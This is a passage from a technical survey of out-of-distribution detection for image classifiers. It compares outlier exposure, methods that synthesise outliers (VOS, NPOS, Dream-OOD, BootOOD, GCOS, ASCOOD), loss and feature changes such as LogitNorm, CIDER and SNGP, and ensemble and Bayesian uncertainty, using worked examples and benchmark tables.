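In *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) first filter the stream for probable outliers. They train a classifier on the labelled data. For each input in the stream, they treat the classifier's predicted label as correct and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. They subtract the average gradient on labelled in-distribution data from each of these gradients, find the direction in which the differences are largest overall, and score each input by the squared length of its difference along that direction.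 Inputs that score higher than nearly all in-distribution data become candidate outliers, and a second classifier learns to separate them from the labelled data.

They prove bounds on the errors of both the filter and the final detector. The bounds require a smooth loss, a model that can fit the ID data well, and enough labelled and unlabelled examples. They also require the gradients on the stream to differ sufficiently from those on ID data, which may not hold for OOD inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence. If the classifier gives an image of a dog a probability of 0.987 for "cat", treating "cat" as the correct label produces a gradient close to zero, much as it would for a real cat. The filter would probably leave that dog out of the candidates. A uniform prediction produces a much larger gradient, but a threshold on the MSP would already catch that input.

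Neither guarantee covers a kind of OOD input that is missing from the stream. An operator can collect fresh data and retrain, but the first examples of each new kind arrive before the detector has learned from them.

### Familiar classes that look different

Making a network unsure about a wide range of images can also make it unsure about images it should recognise. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Li and colleagues trained networks with and without outlier exposure. They tested the networks on photographs of the same classes from two other datasets, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy under these covariate shifts by over 10%, averaged over three training runs.

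A network that gives an image a probability of 0.34 for cat and 0.33 for each of two other classes still labels it a cat, but when the logits are this close, a small disturbance can change which is largest, and with it the label. The choice of outliers may have made the effect worse. Both of the other datasets contain ImageNet images, as did the outliers, so the network may have learned to be unsure about images that look like these.

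Li and colleagues also report a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Other studies found much smaller losses. Wan and colleagues, using the same kind of network and the same outliers, measured a fall from 95.1% to 94.6%. Bitterwolf and colleagues, using OpenImages, measured a fall from 95.2% to 95.1%. An engineer who checks accuracy only on held-out images similar to the training set could therefore miss most of the damage.

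Li and colleagues conclude that developers must choose deliberately between classifying shifted inputs correctly and detecting them as out-of-distribution (OOD). They see this as part of a wider mismatch between classifiers and OOD detection. One response is to separate the two tasks within the network by adding a discriminator that shares layers with the classifier but has its own output, so the class probabilities for outliers need not be uniform. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, a classifier trained this way reached 95.3% accuracy, slightly higher than the ordinary classifier. That accuracy was measured on unshifted images, so it only partly supports separating the tasks.

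Training on deployment data makes the conflict sharper, because a real stream contains blurred and badly lit pictures of known classes. A detector trained to accept as few stream inputs as possible may learn to flag these pictures, since they also differ from the labelled data. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) includes them in its model of the stream as a third group, beside ordinary ID inputs and new classes. It keeps the constrained optimisation but requires labelled ID images to have energies well below the threshold, rather than anywhere below it. If a blurred picture of a dog has a somewhat higher energy than a clear one, this margin leaves room to accept it, and the classifier can still learn to label it correctly.

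The method depends on blurred dogs being closer to clear dogs than new classes are. That is plausible for mild blur and distant classes, but a wolf may be closer to the training dogs than a cartoon dog is. Wang and colleagues propose judging detectors by outlier-aware accuracy, which accounts for the tension between recognising shifted inputs and detecting them. With such a measure, a method could no longer improve its result by rejecting every unusual-looking image.

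## Training with generated outliers

Many tasks lack a collection of outliers varied enough, and close enough to future OOD inputs, for outlier exposure to work well. A hospital training a classifier of eye diseases can easily find photographs of furniture, but a network can reject those by colour alone, and scans of diseases left out of training may be rare. The most informative outliers usually lie near the edge of the training classes, where the network still confuses familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Several methods try to generate such outliers from the training data, either as images or as feature vectors.

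### Virtual outlier synthesis

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, generate feature vectors, because a network computes far fewer features than an image has pixels. Their method, virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), fits a Gaussian to the features of each class $k$, with the same class means and common covariance as the Mahalanobis score:

$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} h(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sum_{i:\,y_i=k} \big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_k\big)\big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_k\big)^\top$$

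Here $N_k$ is the number of examples of class $k$ and $N$ is the total. The features change as the network trains, so VOS stores the latest 1,000 feature vectors of each class and keeps updating the estimates. It then draws random vectors from each class's Gaussian and keeps those whose density is below a small threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{V}_k = \big\{\, v \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\mu_k, \hat\Sigma) \;:\; \mathcal{N}(v;\, \hat\mu_k, \hat\Sigma) < \epsilon \,\big\}$$

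Suppose there is only one feature, and for cats it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Five random draws give −1.2, −0.4, 0.3, 2.1 and 3.9. Their densities are about 0.19, 0.37, 0.38, 0.04 and 0.0002, so if we keep only draws with a density below 0.001, we keep only 3.9. Du and colleagues drew 10,000 vectors per class in their experiments and kept the least likely one. With one feature, that draw would typically lie about four standard deviations from the mean.

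The kept vector is less extreme when there are many features. For a Gaussian with 128 features, a typical draw has a Mahalanobis distance of about 11.3 from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 draws has a distance of about 14. So if the Gaussian fits the features, the outliers are only about a quarter farther from the mean than ordinary examples.

Each outlier $v$ then passes through the classification head, which gives it logits and therefore an energy $E(v)$. A small extra network $\phi$ turns the energy into a probability of being ID:

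$$p_{\text{ID}}(E) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\phi(E)}}$$

Training adds a binary loss to the usual cross-entropy, multiplied by a weight:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log p_{\text{ID}}(E(x))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\log\big(1-p_{\text{ID}}(E(v))\big)\big]$$

For example, if $\phi(E) = E + 4$, an ID image with an energy of −6.01 and an outlier with an energy of −2.01 each have a loss of about 0.13. An outlier with an energy of −6.01 would have a loss of 2.14, and training would raise its energy. Unlike the earlier energy loss, this one has no margins to choose. After training, $p_{\text{ID}}$ is the detection score.

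Du and colleagues mainly tested VOS on object detection, where a network finds and labels the objects in a picture. With photographs from another collection as OOD inputs, VOS raised the AUROC from 83.7% for the ordinary energy score to 88.7%, and lowered the FPR95 from 56.9% to 47.5%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it lowered the average FPR95 from 33.0% to 24.9%.

In the object-detection test, replacing the VOS outliers with vectors of pure Gaussian noise gave an AUROC of 86.0%, so almost half of the gain from VOS did not depend on placing the outliers at the edge of a class. Using real ID features with added noise as outliers gave 68.0%, much worse than using no outliers, perhaps because many of these vectors still resembled the training classes.

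### Outliers from images, features and text

An older approach generates whole images. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) trains a classifier together with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator $G$ that produces images and a discriminator $D$ that estimates the probability that an image is real. In the form given by *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the generator minimises

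$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G}\big[\log(1-D(x')) + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x')\big)\big]$$

The first term is low for images that look like training data. The second measures how far the classifier's prediction is from the uniform distribution $U$, so it is low when the classifier gives every class about the same probability. An image for which both terms are low should lie near the edge of the training distribution. The classifier is trained to give near-uniform predictions on these images. Training alternates between the two networks.

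Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, return to feature vectors but drop the Gaussian assumption. Their method, NPOS, applies the nearest-neighbour score to the training examples themselves. Feature vectors far from their $k$-th neighbour probably lie at the edge of the data. Around each such vector $z_i$, NPOS draws several candidates

$$v \sim \mathcal{N}(z_i, \sigma^2 I)$$

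and keeps the one furthest from its own $k$-th neighbour in the training set. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that such sampling is too monotonous. They move through the feature space in a chain of random steps instead, to reach more varied outliers.

*Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces Dream-OOD, a method that turns sampled vectors into photorealistic pictures using Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Dream-OOD first trains an image encoder whose output for a picture of a hen lies close to Stable Diffusion's internal vector for the word "hen". It then samples vectors at the edge of each class, as NPOS does, and gives them to Stable Diffusion in place of the word's vector. It uses the resulting pictures to train the classifier with an energy loss like that of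 VOS. People can look at these outliers, which is impossible with feature vectors.

Du and colleagues compared all four methods using 100 ImageNet classes as ID data, with averages over four OOD test sets:

| Method | Form of the outliers | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | none | 48.7% | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| ReAct | none | 41.2% | 91.6% | 87.6% |
| GAN | images | 85.4% | 67.0% | 79.5% |
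| VOS | features, Gaussian | 49.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| NPOS | features, nearest neighbours | 44.0% | 89.0% | 85.4% |
| Dream-OOD | images, from text vectors | 38.8% | 92.0% | 87.5% |

VOS improved on the energy score of an ordinary network here by only half a point of AUROC. Dream-OOD did best, but its FPR95 was only 2.4 points lower than that of ReAct, which needs no retraining. The NPOS average covers very different results, with an FPR95 of 9% on textures but 54% on plants and animals, where the energy score had 32.5%.

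Tao and colleagues had obtained much better results with NPOS on 100 ImageNet classes, where its FPR95 was 5.8%, compared with 19.2% for VOS. They fine-tuned CLIP, a large network already trained on images and captions. Sampling around edge points depends on features that separate the classes well, so the quality of the starting network may explain much of the difference.

### Mixtures of two classes

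Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, aim at near-OOD inputs, which they expect to lie between the known classes. They create an outlier by mixing the features of two images from different classes:

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\, h_i + (1-\lambda)\, h_j$$

The method relies on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the class means end up equally far from their common centre and evenly spread around it. If $r$ is that distance and there are $K$ classes, a mixture of two class means lies at a distance from the centre given by

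$$\lVert \tilde h_{\text{mix}} \rVert^2 = r^2\Big[1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\frac{K}{K-1}\Big]$$

With ten classes and an equal mixture, the distance is $\tfrac{2}{3}r$, so mixtures are closer to the centre than ID features. BootOOD strengthens this difference by training mixtures towards several target distances below $r$, and it trains an extra output to tell these distances apart. Another penalty stops mixtures from pointing in the same direction as the weights of a class. The extra output is not needed after training, and detection uses an ordinary post-hoc score.

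Wang and colleagues report AUROCs on near-OOD inputs of 92.4% for CIFAR-10, 83.1% for CIFAR-100 and 84.2% for 200 ImageNet classes. For comparison, nearest neighbours reached 90.7% on CIFAR-10, and the largest logit reached 81.6% on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues used a different score for each dataset. The length of the feature vector worked best on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 43.1%, worse than chance, so the CIFAR-100 figure uses the entropy of the class probabilities.

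That failure is hard to reconcile with the method's aim of making unfamiliar features shorter. Wang and colleagues chose the scores using held-out ID data, which cannot be used to measure how well a score separates ID from OOD inputs. An engineer with a new dataset would not know in advance which score to use.

### Directions in which a class hardly varies

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, keep the feature vectors of VOS but choose their direction and distance more deliberately. For each class, their method (GCOS) uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the features vary most. It sets aside the directions that together account for 90% of the variance and picks a direction $u$ from the rest. An outlier is then

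$$v = \mu_k \pm \alpha u$$

Members of the class hardly vary along $u$, so even a modest step in that direction gives an unlikely vector. To choose the step size $\alpha$, GCOS computes Mahalanobis scores for held-out ID examples, finds the 95th and 99th percentiles, and draws $\alpha$ at random from the range that puts the outlier's score between them. For example, if the variance along $u$ is 0.25, a step of $\alpha$ has a squared distance of $\alpha^2/0.25$, so percentiles of 4 and 9 would put $\alpha$ between 1 and 1.5. Smaller steps would produce vectors too similar to real examples, and larger ones would produce outliers that are too easy to recognise.

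Their main tests use small, specialised datasets. The figures are AUROCs, and the last column gives averages over five runs of GCOS from a separate table:

| ID data and OOD inputs | No outliers | VOS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, new colours | 85.6% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| Dog breeds, new breeds | 88.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Industrial products, defects | 94.9% | 80.4% | 95.6% | 98.7% |
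| Diabetic eye disease, other eye diseases | 69.7% | 70.5% | 79.2% | 76.6% |

The repeated runs weaken the claim that GCOS is consistently better. Its average is below the published VOS result on digits and dogs, but well above it on industrial products and eye diseases. On dogs, its FPR95 is 0% in the main result but averages 24% over the five runs. Familiar digits in new colours are also a covariate shift, which many researchers would want a detector to accept.

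On standard datasets, GCOS gave no clear improvement over VOS. On CIFAR-10, both had an average AUROC of 90.8%, but GCOS had a higher FPR95 (43.3% against 36.0%). With 100 ImageNet classes, GCOS had an AUROC of 94.3% and VOS 94.1%. The choice of direction therefore seems to matter on some specialised tasks, but there is little sign that it helps in general.

### Training images with the object destroyed

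*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, CVPR 2026) presents ASCOOD, a method that creates outliers in pixel space without an image generator. It is meant for two difficult cases. In fine-grained tasks, unseen classes differ from the known ones only in details, as one aircraft model differs from another. In tasks with a spurious correlation, the background predicts the label during training, as green pastures predict cows, so the model may fail to detect a new object on a familiar background.

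ASCOOD calculates how the logit of the correct class depends on each pixel and takes a large step in the direction that raises it:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial x}$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, one on a bird and one in the background, and the bird's logit is $2x_1 + 0.1x_2$. A step with $\alpha = 3$ changes the bird pixel by 6 and the background pixel by only 0.3, and raises the logit by about 12. In a real image, such a step ruins the bird but leaves most of the background intact, even though the network may become more confident. The network learns to give the altered image uniform class probabilities. ASCOOD also rescales the features to limit overconfidence.

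Regmi defines FPR95 the other way round, as Zhang and colleagues do, so the comparison below uses the AUROC:

| ID data and OOD inputs | MSP | VOS | NPOS | Outlier exposure | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, unseen models | 80.5% | 85.4% | 72.0% | 82.9% | 89.8% |
| Cars, unseen models | 87.1% | 86.4% | 56.0% | 85.6% | 91.9% |
| Birds, familiar backgrounds without them | 77.2% | 78.7% | 89.0% | 92.6% | 97.5% |
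| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 78.5% | 81.4% | 84.1% | 86.8% | 91.4% |

VOS and NPOS did worse on cars than the MSP of an ordinary classifier, and NPOS was barely better than chance. When Regmi subtracted the gradient instead of adding it, the AUROC on cars fell from 91.9% to 86.3%. Both operations ruin the object, but subtraction makes the network less confident, so training has less to correct.

The outliers do not account for the whole result. With the same outliers and loss but without the rescaled features, the AUROC on cars was 90.2%. When Regmi used an energy loss, rescaling the features lowered the AUROC. The other methods in the table did not use this combination of loss and features, so the table compares complete training recipes.

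### Outliers in the wrong place

A generated outlier is harmful if it looks like a real member of a class, because the network then learns to treat familiar inputs as outliers. In the one-dimensional VOS example, the outlier at 3.9 is useful if the dog class has a mean of 10, but if the mean is 4, then 3.9 is a typical value for a dog. VOS would not exclude this outlier, because it checks how likely a vector is only under the class it was sampled from.

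NPOS can fail in a different way, by generating outliers that are too close to the training data. In theory it rejects every candidate whose density under the training data is too high, but the faster version used in practice keeps whichever of several candidates is furthest from the data, even if that one is still close. *OVOR* (2024), a paper on learning new classes in stages, reports that NPOS can output vectors that lie among the training examples. Such vectors have energies very far from the target for outliers, so they can have a large effect on the loss.

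Changes to images can also be too weak to produce outliers. Some methods use rotated training images as outliers, but *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that an aeroplane turned by 90° is still an aeroplane. ASCOOD relies on the network it is training to identify the important pixels, and Regmi acknowledges that the method may produce no true outliers early in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026), image generation sometimes also altered familiar objects, so the method has to restore those regions to keep them out of the outlier class.

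Generated outliers may be unlike the inputs that later arrive, even if they lie outside every class. BootOOD places its outliers between classes, and a plot by Karzanov and Detyniecki shows GCOS outliers mostly on the far sides of two neighbouring classes. An unfamiliar input may produce features in neither place. On industrial products, VOS lowered the AUROC from 94.9% to 80.4%, so training with outliers in unsuitable places can be worse than training without outliers.

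Feature vectors are also limited because they enter the network after the feature extractor. Training on them can adjust the boundary drawn by the later layers, but it gives the extractor no new images from which to learn a distinction. In the earlier experiment, dogs and cats had almost the same features, so a boundary that excluded the dogs would also have excluded many cats. Generated images can in principle teach the extractor a distinction it is missing, if the images contain that distinction.

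Generated outliers, like collected ones, help more when they are varied. The street-scene method generates objects from a list of 90 classes, 20 of which occur in its test sets. Removing those 20 made detection worse, which the paper attributes to reduced variety rather than to the lost overlap with the test sets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that adding more kinds of generated text narrowed the gap to a detector trained on the original OOD data.

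### Comparisons with collected outliers

A comparison between generated and collected outliers is fair if both methods use the same network and ID data, and if a developer could realistically obtain the collected outliers. The test in the VOS paper comes close to meeting these conditions. Du and colleagues trained the same object-detection network with outlier exposure, using OpenImages photographs with the ID classes removed, and got an AUROC of 90.2%, compared with 88.7% for VOS. The two methods used different losses and the result covers only one OOD dataset, but it suggests that generated features can work nearly as well as real outliers, even when suitable photographs are available.

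The evidence on BootOOD conflicts. Wang and colleagues conclude that BootOOD beats every method that uses collected outliers on CIFAR-100. But Wan and colleagues found that ordinary outlier exposure had an AUROC five points higher than BootOOD's on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, though overlap between the outliers and test images may have inflated outlier exposure's score. With 200 ImageNet classes, where the overlap is less of a problem, the two methods are almost equal, at 84.5% and 84.2%.

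Regmi's comparison favours generated outliers partly because the collected outliers were poorly matched to the task. For the bird classifier, they were photographs of cars, which could do little to teach it to reject a photograph of an empty lake. The comparison is realistic for a developer who has no better outliers, but photographs of lakes and forests without birds are easy to find and would be a stronger baseline.

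Dream-OOD belongs with the methods that use outside data, although it generates its outliers instead of collecting them. It generates them with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on five billion image-caption pairs, so the outliers can contain things that never appear in the ID data. That training might be of little use for a rare kind of medical scan.

### Accuracy and computation

Most of these methods lose little accuracy on ordinary ID images. VOS lowered it from 94.8% to 94.7% on CIFAR-10. ASCOOD lowered it from 77.3% to 76.6% on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 92.7% to 94.2% on cars, and BootOOD raised it from 77.2% to 78.9% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell more with the GAN and NPOS on ImageNet, by about eight and two points respectively. These tests do not measure accuracy on images of familiar classes that look different from the training images, where outlier exposure lowered accuracy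 most.

In the street-scene experiments, training with a quarter of the outliers gave most of the improvement in OOD detection with no measurable loss on the known classes. Adding more outliers improved detection further but reduced performance on those classes.

These methods differ far more in computation than in accuracy. Dream-OOD runs a diffusion model for every outlier image. BootOOD needs only mixtures, which take little computation, but it first trains the classifier until neural collapse appears, after about 70 to 100 epochs in its experiments. ASCOOD computes an extra gradient for each image and then processes the altered image as well.

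GCOS avoids generating images, but the time it takes to generate outliers grows in proportion to the number of classes. Karzanov and Detyniecki measured 36 milliseconds per training batch with ten classes, 380 with 100 and 3,845 with 1,000. At 1,600 batches per epoch, that adds about ten minutes to each epoch with 100 classes. With 1,000 classes, the same number of batches would take an extra hour and three quarters.

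## Changing the loss or the features without outliers

Other methods change the loss, the features or the starting weights instead of collecting or generating outliers. Each is based on an explanation of why ordinary classifiers are overconfident. One method trains briefly on random noise, but the rest use only the labelled training images, so their effect on a photograph of an airplane is still a by-product of learning to classify cats, dogs and horses.

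### Logits of a fixed length

In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues remove cross-entropy's incentive for ever larger logits with a method called LogitNorm. During training, it divides the logits by the length of the logit vector before the softmax:

$$\ell(x,y) = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/(\tau \lVert f \rVert)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j/(\tau \lVert f \rVert)}}, \qquad \lVert f \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j f_j^2}$$

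Here $\tau$ is a constant that sets the scale of the normalised logits. The cat picture with logits (6, 1, 1) has a logit vector of length 6.16, so dividing by the length gives (0.973, 0.162, 0.162). With $\tau = 1$, the loss is 0.636. Doubling the logits to (12, 2, 2) nearly eliminates the ordinary loss but leaves the normalised loss at 0.636. To lower the normalised loss, training has to change the direction of the vector. At (6, −3, −3), for example, the loss is 0.462.

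With ten classes and $\tau = 1$, the loss cannot fall below about 0.80, and such a high minimum makes training difficult. Wei and colleagues therefore used $\tau = 0.04$ for CIFAR-10. They tuned $\tau$ on Gaussian noise, so the method needed no real OOD images.

The division applies only during training. Afterwards the detector computes the MSP from the raw logit vector, which is longer on average for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. The average length was 1.48 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 for house numbers, compared with 12.80 and 10.91 after ordinary training. The average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 49.5% to 15.7%, and accuracy hardly changed.

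This difference in length is a by-product, like the energy gap after ordinary training. The loss does not require it, because multiplying any input's logits by a positive constant leaves the loss unchanged. Shortening the logits is not enough to produce the difference. When Wei and colleagues added a penalty on logit length to ordinary cross-entropy, the average lengths dropped to 1.90 and 1.74, but the FPR95 rose to 57.6%.

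Short logit vectors also make the raw top probability far too low. With ten classes and a logit vector of length 1.48, the top probability can be at most 0.35, although the classifier is right about 95% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 67 percentage points, compared with 3 after ordinary training. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data, reduced the gap to 0.4 points, compared with 0.7 for an ordinary network with the same correction. The probabilities therefore need rescaling before they can be read as chances of being right.

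The benefit depends on the detection score and the test images. With the energy score, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an FPR95 of 26.8%, and LogitNorm lowered it only to 19.1%. On CIFAR-100, LogitNorm lowered the MSP's average FPR95 from 79.8% to 58.5%, but on photographs of places the rate fell only from 81.1% to 80.2%.

LogitNorm did less well in an independent test on CIFAR-100. In *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured an average FPR95 of 78.4% for LogitNorm. For an ordinary network, they measured 83.1% with the MSP and 70.7% with the energy score. They used another architecture and slightly different test sets. But even on house numbers, which both papers used, LogitNorm's FPR95 was 60% in their test and 46% in the original one, so its benefit may depend on the network or the training recipe.

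### Compact classes at wide angles

Ming and colleagues' own method, CIDER, changes the features. A classifier only needs to separate its classes enough to distinguish them, which may leave little room between them for unfamiliar inputs. CIDER makes each class compact and pushes the classes further apart.

CIDER is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing examples so that images of the same class get similar features and images of different classes get dissimilar ones. The supervised contrastive loss (SupCon) compares pairs of images. CIDER instead compares each image with class prototypes, which are directions that each represent one class.

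A small extra network turns the features of each image into 128 numbers, which CIDER scales to length one. Every image thus becomes a point $z$ on a sphere. The prototype $\mu_c$ is a running average of the vectors of class $c$, rescaled to length one after each update. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{z_i^\top \mu_{y_i}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_i^\top \mu_j/\tau}}, \qquad L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} e^{\mu_i^\top \mu_j/\tau}$$

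The compactness loss $L_{\text{comp}}$ is ordinary cross-entropy, with the similarity between image and prototype, divided by $\tau$, as the logit. The image and prototype vectors both have length one, so no logit can exceed $1/\tau$. CIDER, like LogitNorm, therefore prevents training from continually lowering the loss by making the logits larger. The dispersion loss $L_{\text{dis}}$ falls as the prototypes move apart. After training, the detector uses an input's distance to the nearest training examples.

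Ming and colleagues measured the resulting angles with CIFAR-10 as ID data:

| Training loss | Angle between classes | Angle between an image and its class | Extra angle of OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| SupCon | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

The last column shows how much farther OOD images are from their nearest prototype than ID images are, averaged over five OOD datasets. If ten directions are all the same angle apart, that angle can be at most 96.4°, so CIDER comes fairly close to the widest possible spacing.

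Suppose a fox's vector lies midway between the cat and dog prototypes, which are separated by the average angle. After ordinary training, the fox would be 33.6° from either prototype, only about 9° further than a typical cat or dog is from its own. After CIDER, it would be 43.8° away, about 22° further than a typical cat or dog.

On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score had an average FPR95 of 80.2% after ordinary training, 67.2% after SupCon and 44.4% after CIDER. All three results used the same type of detector, so the improvement must come mostly from the training. However, the improvement was uneven across test datasets. Adding the dispersion loss to the compactness loss raised the AUROC from 85.8% to 96.3% on one collection of scenes (LSUN) but lowered it from 79.6% to 73.4% on another (Places365).

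The fox example also assumes that unfamiliar inputs fall between the classes. In the earlier experiment with airplanes, cats and trucks, the dogs overlapped with the cats. CIDER would draw the cats together and move them away from the trucks, but neither of its losses requires the network to learn how a dog differs from a cat.

### Features that preserve distance

Dogs can look like cats to a detector because a network is free to map different inputs to the same features. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, restrict this freedom. Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), aims for features that satisfy

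$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for any two inputs, with $0 < L_1 < 1 < L_2$. The lower bound prevents different inputs from collapsing onto the same features. The upper bound prevents small, meaningless changes to an image from having a large effect.

SNGP uses residual networks, in which each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input. Spectral normalisation limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. If two inputs' corrections never differ by more than $\alpha$ times the distance between the inputs, with $\alpha < 1$, the triangle inequality gives

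$$(1-\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert (x+g(x)) - (x'+g(x')) \rVert \le (1+\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, two inputs that are 8 units apart remain at least 4 units apart after one block. Each further block can halve the distance again, so after ten blocks the guaranteed minimum is only about a thousandth of the original distance. A real network may shrink distances far less, but the bound alone does not ensure a usable gap.

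SNGP also replaces the output layer, so that confidence depends on distance from the training data instead of distance from the boundary between the classes. The replacement is a Gaussian process, which treats each logit as an unknown random function. Before training, its values at two inputs with features $h$ and $h'$ have the correlation

$$k(h,h') = e^{-\lVert h-h' \rVert^2/2}$$

Such a function is called a kernel. At a distance of 3, the correlation is 0.011, so a training example that far away provides almost no information about the logit. The variance of the logit is therefore low near the training data and rises towards its starting value of 1 as the input moves away. An exact calculation would be too slow for large datasets, so SNGP approximates the process with a layer of random cosine functions and learned output weights.

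Liu, Lin and colleagues also derive what a classifier should predict if the labels of unfamiliar inputs could be anything. It minimises the worst-case squared error of its probabilities by outputting the same mixture that outlier exposure would ideally learn. This mixture moves towards uniform probabilities as the input becomes less likely to be ID. SNGP has no outliers to estimate that likelihood from, so it uses distance instead.

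In tests with two-dimensional data, SNGP was the only network-based method whose uncertainty grew with distance from the training examples much as an exact Gaussian process's does. Liu, Lin and colleagues also tested it on CIFAR images and on user requests to a chatbot. They report that it was competitive with an ensemble of networks at detecting OOD inputs, though SNGP runs only one network.

These results depend on measuring distance in a way that reflects differences in meaning. Pixel distance can fail to do this, because two photographs of cats can differ in more pixels than photographs of a cat and a dog in similar poses. Liu, Lin and colleagues argue that the two bounds together usually preserve differences in meaning, but the bounds do not imply this.

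### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

A single network's predictions also don't reflect that other networks would fit the training data equally well. A deep ensemble averages the class probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting weights. A Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over the weights, the prior, and updates it with the training data to get the posterior, then averages predictions over the posterior. Doing this exactly is impractical for a large network, so engineers use approximations and sometimes apply the Bayesian method only to the last layer.

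Both approaches make it possible to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Entropy, $\mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability. With $\theta$ for the weights, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits into

$$\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(\cdot \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathcal{H}(p(\cdot \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta)$$

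The first term on the right is the uncertainty within each network's prediction. The mutual information $I(y;\theta)$ measures how much the networks disagree and is called epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two networks trained to classify cats, dogs and horses are given an image of an airplane. One predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the other predicts (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). The average is (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), with an entropy of 0.86. Each network's own entropy is 0.39, so the disagreement is 0.46. If both networks predicted (0.475, 0.475, 0.05) for a blurred animal, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. A detector based on disagreement could therefore flag the airplane and accept the animal. The MSP of the averaged prediction can't separate them because it is 0.475 for both.

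Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty measures doubt about the weights, which shrinks as ID data accumulate. With unlimited ID data, the posterior would settle on one set of weights and models drawn from it would no longer disagree, even though OOD inputs could still appear. To illustrate this, they fitted a Bayesian linear layer that distinguished airplanes, dogs and trucks using the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection worsened toward the level of a single ordinary network.

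A linear model with one weight shows why. Let the output be $wx$, with a prior variance of 1 for $w$ and noise of variance 1. After $n$ training examples, all at $x=1$, the variance of the output at a new input $x^*$ is

$$\frac{(x^*)^2}{1+n}$$

At $x^* = 10$, the variance falls from 50 after one example to 0.01 after 9,999. It becomes this small even though the input is far from the training data, because the model assumes that a single weight applies to every input.

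The best reply is that more flexible models do not make this assumption. Consider a Gaussian process with the kernel $e^{-|x-x'|}$, and suppose that so much data have arrived that its values are known exactly everywhere between 0 and 1. At a distance $d$ outside that interval, its variance is still

$$1 - e^{-2d}$$

which is about 0.86 at $d = 1$. Further data from inside the interval would not lower it. The amount of ID data alone therefore does not decide whether uncertainty disappears elsewhere, since this also depends on how strongly the model links familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones.

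This answers the general argument, but it does not show that practical methods work. SNGP has a smoother kernel, which carries information further from the data. It also uses a fixed number of random cosine functions, and with enough varied data the model could become certain of their weights. Distance in feature space does not help if the model gives dogs the same features as cats. No amount of ID data forces the networks in an ensemble to agree on airplanes, but ordinary training does not make them disagree either, and networks with the same architecture and data may well make the same mistake. Li and colleagues are also right that all these methods measure uncertainty about the label, which indicates an OOD input only if the model has been built to become uncertain away from its data.

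### Random noise before training

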